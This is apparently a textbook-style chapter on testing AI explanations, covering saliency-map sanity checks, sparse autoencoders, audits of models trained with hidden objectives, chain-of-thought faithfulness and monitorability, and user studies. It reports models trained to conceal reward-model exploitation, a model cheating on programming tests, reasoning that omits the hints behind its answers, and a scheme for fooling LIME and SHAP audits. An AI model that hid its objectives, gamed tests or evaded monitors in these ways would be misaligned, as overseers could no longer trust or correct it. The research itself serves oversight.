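In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether an explanation depends on the model at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. In another, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps hardly differ, the method cannot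 be showing what the network learned.

Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions that most influence the output through the network's last spatial layer. Guided backpropagation failed, both alone and combined with Grad-CAM, because the maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which may be why people found them convincing.

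Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. After randomisation, the map still showed the outline of a bird, but its positive and negative signs no longer matched the original. The method multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so the input image remains visible in the map. Something similar could happen with a credit model if debt is in dollars and credit history is in years. The large dollar amounts could make debt rank as the most important feature for any network, trained or untrained.

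Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness, since a method that returned random noise would also pass. Failing them is stronger evidence of unfaithfulness, but the result can depend on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now passed, with maps that highlighted the relevant object and looked clearly different from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph with a single object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight much the same pixels, so the test can hardly distinguish them.

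### Stability under small changes

Stability tests check whether similar cases get similar explanations. A common measure, maximum sensitivity, makes small random changes δ to the input x, recomputes the explanation E each time, and reports the largest change:

max ‖ E(x + δ) − E(x) ‖

Other tests repeat the calculation on the same input, because methods such as LIME and RISE alter the input at random and can give a different explanation on each run. *Beyond aggregate scores* (2026), a study of camera systems that check whether a driver's eyes are open, computed RISE maps for 64 images with three separate sets of 2,048 random masks and compared the results. A lender could run the same kind of test to see whether an applicant who asks twice would get two different reasons for the same decision.

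An explanation can be stable without being informative. A lender that sent every applicant the same letter would get a perfect score for stability. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in real methods when it compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. The most stable method on one network was attention rollout, which traces how the network combines information from different parts of a picture. Its sensitivity was only 0.09, but its maps were nearly flat and barely located the object.

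A faithful explanation can also be unstable. Suppose the lender uses one rule for loans under $50,000 and another for larger ones. Two applicants who ask for $49,900 and $50,100 could both be refused, for different reasons. Letters that accurately explained the refusals would differ sharply, and the method would score worse on a stability test as a result.

Average scores can mislead here too. Nishankar and colleagues measured the sensitivity of Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, over 100 images on one network. The average was 18.1, but the median was 2.0, and one image had a value of 523.

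### Tasks with known reasons

The most direct test of an attribution is to compare it with ground truth. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, did this for nine methods. They started from computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, such as a beak, wings and a tail, whose combination determines the species. The training pictures included birds with parts missing, so a bird without wings was not unfamiliar to the network. The true importance g of a part was the drop in the network's output when that part was removed:

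g = f(bird) − f(bird without the part)

The image test used silhouettes of the birds. For time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues converted each outline into a sequence of distances from the bird's centre. For tabular data, they used three numerical inputs on a scale of 100 steps, and defined the true importance of an input as the change in output when it moved down one step. They scored the similarity between each explanation and the truth, with 1 as a perfect match. These are the average scores of five of the methods:

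| Method | Images | Time series | Tabular data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | – | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | – | 0.642 |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP estimated by sampling) | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | – |

No method did well on all the types of data tested. The ranking also depended on the scoring measure. LIME had the lowest similarity on images but the highest score, 0.932 out of 1, on a measure of whether a map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues explain that the regions given to LIME already separated the bird from the background. LIME put little weight on the background but failed to identify which parts of the bird mattered.

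Some of the scores reflect the set-up of the tests more than the quality of the methods. The tabular test defined the truth as the effect of a small change in one input. Plain gradients measure nearly the same thing, so a score near 1 was almost guaranteed. Integrated gradients and KernelSHAP compared each case with a baseline of zero, so they measured something different. KernelSHAP's score of 0.007 also reflects its settings. It treated every point in a sequence of up to 1,251 as a separate input, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that a small set of comparison data may have made its result worse.

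The same definition of truth gives odd results when applied to the lender. Removing either trait reverses the refusal, so both are equally important. The Shapley values based on the population are 0.855 and 0.055. Rescaled to add up to 1, they would get a similarity of only 0.56, although they are a correct answer to another question. At the stricter lender, which refuses anyone with either trait, removing only one trait does not reverse the refusal. The "true" importance of both would therefore be zero, even though they are the only reasons for the refusal.

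Another approach is to write a model's rule by hand and check explanations against it. Guidotti did this in 2021 with rule-based models. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes Guidotti's finding that explanation methods could reproduce a model's outputs closely and still miss relevant inputs or give them the wrong weights. This evidence is harder to dismiss because the model's rule is known. But hand-written rules are far simpler than large networks, and methods that need a network's gradients cannot run on them. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues regard synthetic tests as a complement to evaluation in real applications.

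### Testing the tests

Tomsett and colleagues examined the metrics themselves using two ideas from psychological testing, validity and reliability. A metric is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. Checking validity would require the true attribution maps, which nobody has for an ordinary network. Reliability is easier to check, and an unreliable metric cannot be valid.

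They treated each image as a judge that ranks several attribution methods, and calculated how well the judges agreed:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

A consistency value of 1 means that every image produces the same ranking of attribution methods, and 0 means that the rankings are no more consistent than chance. Tomsett and colleagues tested deletion-type metrics on one small image network, with four attribution methods and an edge detector. The scores varied widely between images and changed with details such as whether deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour or random colours. Different metrics did not appear to measure the same property. They concluded that rankings of methods based on such metrics can be untrustworthy.

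Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, repeated the exercise on a much larger scale. Their benchmark, LATEC, applied 17 attribution methods and 20 metrics to images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds, in 7,560 combinations. For four of the methods, the metrics agreed significantly more than chance in only about 27% of cases on images. For three others, they did so in a large majority of cases. Integrated gradients ranked 5th of 17 on the insertion test for images and 14th on the deletion test, although both tests are supposed to measure faithfulness. A developer who wanted to promote the method could report only the insertion test.

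The same is true of the tabular data that lenders use. *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data* (Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) reports that results often change when evaluators adjust the settings of a faithfulness test. A good score may therefore depend more on how the test was set up than on how faithful the explanation is.

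A more recent example is a study by Nishankar and colleagues, dated August 2026, which used 1,000 photographs and one fixed set of settings. One of their faithfulness metrics changes small random sets of pixels and measures whether the output falls most when the changed pixels are those marked as important on the map. The average scores all lay between −0.072 and 0.085 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant (p = 0.57). The default setting changes 224 values at a time, less than half a percent of the picture, which may be too little to affect the output. Nishankar and colleagues also cut the number of repetitions from 100 to 20 to save computing time, and they limit their conclusion to this configuration.

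They also compared two ways of checking whether a map highlights the right object. The first checks whether the map's highest point falls inside a box drawn around the object. Grad-CAM scored 1.00 on three networks, but the boxes were so large that a random point would score about 0.6. The second measures the share of the map's weight that lies inside the object's exact outline. Grad-CAM scored between 0.51 and 0.60 on the same three networks. Both measures assume that the network relied on the object. If it recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map would get a low score, so these tests are closer to measuring plausibility than faithfulness.

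Nishankar and colleagues mainly asked whether a method that works on one kind of network works on another. Convolutional networks scan a picture with small local filters, while vision transformers divide it into patches and relate the patches to one another. On the box test, Grad-CAM scored 0.98 on a convolutional network but only 0.55 on one type of transformer, slightly worse than a random point. Across the eight networks, the rankings of methods had an average correlation of only 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

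Klein and colleagues had found that rankings mostly do carry over between networks. The two results are less contradictory than they seem, because Klein and colleagues combined many metrics and included only one transformer for each type of data, while Nishankar and colleagues included seven newer and more varied networks alongside one convolutional one. Klein and colleagues also named Grad-CAM and its relatives as an exception. A lender or hospital with a newer type of network would still be unwise to rely on a ranking from an older type.

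### What the tests can rule out

Some of the researchers who exposed these problems still recommend automated tests, with more safeguards. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using several metrics and reporting where they disagree. Klein and colleagues propose a fixed procedure in which evaluators rank the methods separately on each metric, then report the average rank and the spread. If the spread is small, the choice of metric has little effect on the conclusion.

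LATEC shows that this can work. On images, LIME came last of 17 on five of the eleven faithfulness metrics and never did better than 9th. An evaluator would have had trouble finding a metric on which it ranked well, so there is a reasonable case against using it on images with those settings. That case does not extend to other data, because LIME had one of the best average ranks for faithfulness on point clouds, which have fewer dimensions.

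*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) compared 14 metrics on nine real methods and three dummy ones, such as random maps, which served as controls. Some pairs of metrics gave highly correlated results, so using both adds little. The dummy methods also exposed weaknesses in the metrics. When a random map beats a real method, either the method or the metric may be at fault. When this happened on ROAR, Hooker and colleagues blamed the methods, but Song and colleagues' blurring experiments suggest that the metric was partly responsible.

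Fixing the settings in advance stops evaluators from choosing ones that favour their own method, but it can leave them with little data. The driver-monitoring study specified five faithfulness metrics beforehand and computed three of them on 500 images. One of the other two, a rescaled insertion score, was valid for all six models on only 49 images.

Metrics can agree and still be wrong. LATEC's three metrics for the complexity of a map agreed almost perfectly, but Klein and colleagues distrusted them because they treat every pixel separately. They therefore rate a few scattered dots as simpler than one compact region, even though most people would find the region easier to read. Klein and colleagues also note that their benchmark only compares methods with one another and does not show how faithful any of them is.

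### Models built to look harmless

So far, this section has considered only model owners with no reason to cheat. A lender that discriminates has a reason to hide it, and in 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that someone can build a discriminatory model for which LIME and SHAP give harmless-looking explanations. Krishna and colleagues list this as a known weakness of both methods.

The trick relies on the altered copies of an applicant's data that both methods run through the model. Many of these copies describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old with a 30-year credit history. A dishonest lender can train a second program to recognise such copies. The model then applies a discriminatory rule to real applicants and an acceptable rule, based on debt and credit history, to any data that looks artificial. Since the explanation comes mostly from the artificial cases, it attributes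 the decision to debt and credit history. The trick would not work for the two-trait lender, because every altered copy is a possible applicant, but real credit models have many more inputs.

A deletion test might even confirm the false explanation. Suppose the model refuses a real applicant because of her neighbourhood, but the explanation attributes the refusal to her debt. When the auditor replaces her debt, the record may look artificial, so the model switches to the respectable rule and approves her. The test counts this change in output as a success for the explanation. ROAR would not help, because it trains new models and doesn't test the lender's own. Randomising the weights would not help either, because it would destroy the hidden rule along with everything else, and the explanation would change as the test requires.

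An auditor who suspects discrimination therefore cannot rely on explanations the lender supplies, or on a standard tool that queries the lender's model with artificial cases. Decisions about real people are harder to disguise, so the auditor can compare approval rates between groups, or look for pairs of real applicants with similar finances in different neighbourhoods. An auditor with access to the model's code can also look for a component that separates real cases from artificial ones, and check that the lender actually uses the model under audit.

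## Experiments on explanations of language models

An attribution for a language model can show which words in a loan application affected the answer, but not how the model interpreted them. Researchers therefore study two other kinds of explanation, one drawn from the model's internal activity and the other from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Both usually lack a ground truth to check them against, so many experimenters plant something themselves, such as a hidden behavior or a misleading hint, and check whether the explanation reveals it.

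### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. These numbers are called activations, and a single one rarely stands for a single idea. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations x at one layer as a much longer list h, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild x from h:

h = ReLU( W₁x + b₁ )

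x̂ = W₂h + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to minimise this loss:

L = ‖ x − x̂ ‖² + λ · Σ |hⱼ|

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The second penalises large entries in h, which pushes most entries to zero. The researcher sets the balance between the two by choosing λ. Each entry of h is called a "feature". Features get their labels later, usually from another language model that is given passages on which a feature is active and generates a description, such as "mentions of debt".

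The autoencoder's training loss does not measure whether its features are meaningful. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an autoencoder with unlimited features could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature at a time. It would be like a phrasebook with a separate entry for every possible sentence, and nobody would learn anything from it.

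The pressure to keep few features active can also distort features that look meaningful. Every mortgage is a debt, so a "debt" feature and a "mortgage" feature would both be active on a mortgage application. The loss is lower if the "debt" feature covers every debt except mortgages. An auditor who saw that the "debt" feature was inactive might wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the applicant's debt. Karvonen and colleagues call this absorption. In their example, a feature for words that begin with S might be active on 95% of such words but inactive on an arbitrary 5%.

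### Scores for autoencoders

Developers usually judge an autoencoder by how well it rebuilds the activations with a given number of active features. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this proxy metric predicts other measures of quality. They trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, and scored them on eight metrics.

One metric tests the labels. A language model reads a feature's description and 14 passages, and predicts which passages activate the feature. This is a simulatability test with a language model in place of the person. Another metric tests whether a few features can be used to remove a bias. Karvonen and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so that it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the features most related to gender and measured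 its accuracy A on a balanced set:

score = ( A after removal − A before ) / ( A of an unbiased classifier − A before )

Reconstruction accuracy, the usual proxy for an autoencoder's quality, was a poor guide. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn concepts at several levels of detail at once, rebuilt activations less accurately than some rivals. But at the usual numbers of active features, they did best on five of the eight metrics, mainly those for detecting concepts and keeping them separate. Adding more features improved reconstruction for every design but made most designs worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues advise against combining the eight scores into one, because any choice of weights would be arbitrary.

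They also report that simpler baseline methods beat the autoencoders on several of the tasks. Comparing autoencoders only with each other therefore cannot show that any of them is worth using.

### Networks that have learned nothing

The randomisation test for heat maps has a counterpart for sparse autoencoders. A researcher trains one autoencoder on a working language model and another on a copy with random weights, then compares the results. The main finding of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) is that automatic scores for labels do not distinguish the two models.

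Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Pythia-1B with a somewhat different scoring method. The autoencoder for the working model scored only slightly higher on the label test than the one for the random model, and both scored far above the raw activations. On other metrics, the autoencoder for the working model was much better than the one for the random model at isolating specified concepts and at removing the bias from the classifier.

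A random network can produce features with accurate labels because it still passes on information about the words it receives. Karvonen and colleagues found that a simple classifier could identify topics, languages and other properties of a text from the random network's activations with 84% accuracy, compared with 94% for the trained network. A label such as "mentions of debt" can therefore correctly describe when a feature is active without describing anything the network has learned.

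Artificial data allow a stricter test, because the researcher knows the true features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three of four leading autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7–9% of the true features.

### Testing a mechanism by changing it

Even a correctly labelled feature may play no part in the decision. A researcher can test whether it does by changing the feature and checking whether the decision changes. Suppose a component of the lender's model is said to represent high debt. The researcher runs the model on the refused applicant, but replaces that component's activity with its activity for someone with low debt. If the component does represent high debt and affects the decision, the refusal should become an approval. At the stricter lender, which refuses anyone with high debt or a short history, the refusal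 should stand because her history is still short.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, used such swaps to compare methods on four tasks. One part of the benchmark tests methods for finding circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit C, Mueller and colleagues replaced everything outside it with activity from an altered sentence and computed

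f = ( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(N) − m(∅) )

m measures how strongly the model prefers the right answer to the answer for the altered sentence. N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every part replaced. If f is 1, the circuit reproduces the full network's preference. Mueller and colleagues computed f for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the network's connections, and took the area between the resulting curve and 1, which would be 0 for a perfect method.

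The best method overall scored between 0.00 and 0.22, compared with 0.68 to 0.75 for random circuits. This method uses a version of integrated gradients to estimate the effect of each connection, because testing every connection separately is too slow for large models. Grade-school science questions were the hardest task.

Mueller and colleagues also trained a network to use a circuit they knew in advance. They scored each method on how well it ranked the true connections above the others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method from the other tests got 0.71. Direct testing of each connection got 0.28, worse than chance, although it had the best score on the Mary and John task (0.02) for GPT-2, an early language model. They suggest that direct testing may have had too few examples, and that testing connections one at a time can miss their joint effects. The stricter lender is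 an example of the second problem, since removing either trait alone changes nothing.

Another part of the benchmark starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for its intermediate steps inside the network. People add 17 and 25 by carrying a one from the units column. If the network does the same, then replacing the carried digit with the one from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change its answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps for which the algorithm and the network give the same output. These are the averages over layers for Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters:

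| Where the method looked for the step | Position of the right answer (science questions) | The right answer itself (science questions) | Carried digit (addition) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the algorithm | 74% | 88% | 54% |
| Raw activations | 69% | 85% | 47% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 55% | 74% | 38% |

For the last two rows, a program learned which activations or features to swap. The autoencoder's features still did worse than the raw activations they were meant to clarify. On a smaller model, Gemma 2, the three approaches scored within two percentage points for the carried digit. Even the best layer of Llama 3.1 reached only 65% on that digit, so carrying the one explains at most part of how the model adds.

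Later entrants to a public competition improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports large gains from methods that allow a non-linear mapping between the algorithm and the network. A complicated enough mapping can match almost any algorithm to a network, so a standard that used this test would have to limit the mapping's complexity.

### Comparisons with simpler tools

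Google DeepMind's interpretability team had worked extensively on sparse autoencoders, and it tested whether they helped with the practical task of detecting requests for harmful help. Some of these requests were hidden by a "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The team (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) expected that a detector based on a few meaningful features would not pick up accidental patterns in its training data and would therefore work better on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

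They compared it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights fitted to labelled examples. With 4,046 training prompts, the linear probe was nearly perfect, even on a test set with new jailbreaks. A detector based on a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. One based on about 20 features fit the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half of the gap.

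Smith and colleagues offer more than one reason for the failure. The autoencoder may have missed a concept that the model uses, or the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In the second case, the autoencoder was right not to find one, and the probe succeeded by combining many other concepts. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about usefulness than about faithfulness, because a probe shows that the activations contain certain information but not that the model relies on it.

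The autoencoders did help the team notice accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) found that simpler methods could find such flaws about as well. After these and other negative results, the DeepMind team lowered the priority of autoencoder research but kept the tool for exploring unexplained failures.

Steering uses features to change what a model writes. If a feature represents debt, strengthening it should make the model write about debt. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compares steering methods. The model receives an ordinary instruction and must include a given concept in its response, which a language model then grades. The simplest baseline, asking for the concept in the prompt, did better than strengthening an autoencoder feature, as did several other simple methods.

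Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the benchmark was unfair to autoencoders because much depends on which feature is used. When they selected and labelled features with their own supervised procedure, steering performed nearly as well as the reference method, LoRA, a form of additional training that takes little compute. This weakens the case that the features themselves are useless. But autoencoders were attractive partly because they find concepts without supervision, and the supervised procedure gives up part of that advantage.

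### Audits of models with planted habits

An audit tests whether an explanation helps someone discover what they did not know to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Four teams who had not been told the objective then investigated the model.

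Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and found the objective using sparse autoencoders, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, attributes the successes largely to access to the training data. Because the fourth team lacked both the data and the weights, its failure does not show how much the tools for examining the model's internals contributed. Searching the data by meaning, which requires no access to those internals, also worked well.

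Human teams cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the auditor in *AuditBench*. They trained versions of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters, each with one of 14 habits. One habit was to praise everything that Anthropic researchers showed the model but treat other users normally. Another was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some versions learned their habit from example conversations and others from documents describing it. Further training, by one of two methods, made the models less likely to disclose the habit when asked. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of habit and training methods.

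The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the habit. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Habit found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and continuations of plain text, with a helper model | 58.0% |
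| Chat and simulated user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced openings to the target's replies, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Chat and changes to internal activity meant to make the target honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the target model's internals. They take it out of its usual role, for example by having it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. A helper model generated many varied prompts for each tool, and without the helper, the tools did no better than chat alone.

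Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. One habit was scepticism about specific laws to regulate AI. In the versions that had learned this habit from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder. The autoencoder's features related to AI governance and criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy. However, two of the tools with a helper model succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

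A correct clue did not always lead to the right conclusion. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. The autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. A different investigator might have made better use of the same information. Changing the model to make it honest was counterproductive, because the altered model often admitted to faults it did not have and the investigator pursued them.

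Success also depended on how the experimenters had planted the habit. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models and 22.2% of audits on the hardest group. The hardest models had learned the habit from example conversations and had received the stronger training against disclosing it. No tool raised the success rate on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone.

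Sheshadri and colleagues caution that a habit from narrow training may leave clearer traces than one that emerges during ordinary development. They also expect more capable investigators to make better use of the tools. The low scores for internal tools therefore apply to this investigator and these targets, and do not show that the tools misrepresent the network's activity.

### Does written reasoning mention the real cause?

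Researchers test whether a chain of thought gives the real cause of an answer by adding a hint to the question:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. Check whether the written reasoning attributes the answer to the hint.

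Only the hint has changed, so it probably caused the switch, although models also change their answers at random and careful tests correct for this. The method gives testers ground truth about one cause without their having to know the network's internals. A lender could add a note to some applications saying that a senior colleague expects a refusal. If the model then refuses more applicants but its reasoning mentions only their debts, the reasoning omits the note's influence.

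*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) made this kind of test well known. In one experiment, the researchers reordered the answer options in the prompt's examples so that the right answer was always A. The models became more likely to choose A even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible justifications without mentioning the pattern.

Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Newer "reasoning models" are trained to reason at length before answering. Chen and colleagues tested them with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When a hint had changed the answer, it appeared in the written reasoning of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25% of the time and in that of DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing the wrong answers that a hint pointed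 to. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most settings it rarely appeared in their reasoning.

Results vary with the hint and the model. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), an earlier study found three reasoning models much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it used only hints that appealed to a user's or expert's opinion. Results also depend on how researchers judge the text. A chain of thought may mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons, and graders can disagree on whether that counts as faithful. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study of how the choice of automatic grader affects measured faithfulness.

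One objection is that planted hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful explanations without them. If a model answers yes to two questions that cannot both be true, and gives a different argument for each answer, it probably did not derive both answers from those arguments. Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on such tests, but their explanations were not entirely faithful.

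Other experimenters edit the reasoning itself. Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut Claude models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same after its supposed reasons are removed, it may not have depended on them. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) reports the criticism that many of these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and do not examine how the network produced them.

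Passing the hint test is also limited evidence of faithfulness. A model that mentions the professor's remark has disclosed one cause but may have left out others that nobody planted. *Lie to Me* describes work suggesting that the reasoning a model writes before answering may be more faithful than the answer the user sees, so the text a lender passes on to an applicant may be less faithful than the reasoning behind it.

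### Reasoning that is useful for monitoring

A chain of thought can be useful without being fully faithful. Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it will refuse an applicant because of her neighbourhood, but misstates how much her debt also counted. An auditor could still catch the discrimination. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if a reader can use it to detect the behaviour they are concerned about. Conversely, *Lie to Me* notes that a model can appear faithful on a test but omit key factors that a monitor would need.

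In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), Von Arx, Deng and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defend monitoring models' written reasoning. They argue that the hints usually used in experiments are too easy. A model can follow a professor's remark without writing anything down, so leaving the remark out of its reasoning is weak evidence of how it would handle a harder task. When using a hint required several steps of work, the models they tested almost always showed that work in their reasoning. A complicated plan to deceive someone might also be visible, because it too would take several steps.

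This defence depends on models needing to write out difficult reasoning, which the newest models need to do less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, which Anthropic published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. Lindsey also reports that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that worked on an older model may therefore miss problems in its successor, so developers would need to test it again on each new model.

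Lindsey gives this decline as one reason to develop monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Anthropic's team used to aim mainly at fully understanding neural networks, but now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar, earlier change by Google DeepMind's team. Both teams still work on internal explanations, but they now put more weight on whether a method solves a practical problem than on a complete account of the network.

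Sparse autoencoders are still used, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a new variant from Anthropic's fellowship programme. The Jacobian lens estimates which concepts a model's middle layers represent from how changes there affect later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by grouping similar activations and discarding groups that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed intermediate steps in the model's reasoning, though they present the work as preliminary. For a monitor, an audit like AuditBench would be a harder test, because the investigator does not know in advance which concepts matter.

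## Experiments with people who receive explanations

A loan officer who gets an explanation with each recommendation from a model might like the explanations, trust the model more, learn to predict its output, catch more of its mistakes or make better decisions. Researchers measure these outcomes separately because an explanation can improve one without changing the others.

### What researchers measure

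Studies measure satisfaction and trust with questionnaires, in which participants rate their agreement with statements about the system. Trust is an attitude, and it can change without a change in reliance, which is whether people follow the system's advice. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 people did a writing task with a language model. An interface that matched the model's claims with evidence lowered their stated trust but did not significantly change how much they relied on the model.

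In a forward simulatability test, the loan officer predicts the model's decision on a new application. In a counterfactual test, she sees a refused application with its explanation and predicts what the model would do if something were different, for example if the debt were low. Tests of error detection count how often people reject wrong advice. Joint accuracy is the share of final decisions that are right, and researchers compare it with the accuracy of the person alone and the AI alone.

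Trust can rise while joint accuracy stays the same. Suppose the officer decides 100 applications, and the model's advice is right for 80 of them.

| | Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 70 of 80 | 10 of 20 | 80 |
| With explanations | 75 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 80 |

With explanations, the officer follows the model 90 times instead of 80, and she would probably report trusting it more. But her overreliance (following the model when it is wrong) has grown as much as her use of good advice. If the model were right 95 times out of 100, the same persuasion would improve her results, although she would be no better at spotting its mistakes.

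### Predicting the model's output

Participants can pass a simulatability test without understanding the model. Some explanations reveal the answer, as LIME does when it displays the model's predicted probability. Participants can also work out the correct answer themselves and assume that the model got it right. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) prevented both. In their forward test, participants saw explanations for one set of cases and then predicted the model's outputs for another set, half of which the model had gotten wrong.

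The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They predicted a model's outputs without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing explanations. One model predicted whether film reviews were positive, and another predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year.

Hase and Bansal compared five explanation methods using 2,166 responses. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points, from an average of about 71%. Explanations that included a similar known case raised accuracy in the counterfactual test by almost 10 points, from about 63%. No other method had a clear effect. These two results are tentative, because Hase and Bansal made 20 such comparisons, and on average one in 20 would pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

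In one case, an explanation gave only the word "bittersweet" as the reason the model classified a review as positive. The edited review no longer contained that word, so the explanation could not help participants predict the model's output. Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions.

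Some researchers now use language models instead of human participants, which is cheaper. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can predict an AI's decisions without using the explanation. A good score may then reflect only the language model's ability to guess.

A readable model should be the easiest kind to predict. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether readability also helps people use a model well. In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model had either two inputs or eight, and participants saw either its formula or only its predictions. The models gave the same predictions for almost every apartment, so little differed except the presentation.

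Participants who saw the two-input formula were the best at predicting the model's output. But they followed the model no more closely than those who used the eight-input model without seeing its formula, even though participants would on average have done better by copying the model's output.

The experiments also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its estimate was far too high. Participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who could not, although the formula was a completely faithful explanation and included the cause of the error. In the last experiment, a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably overloaded participants.

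### Predicting the AI and making the decision

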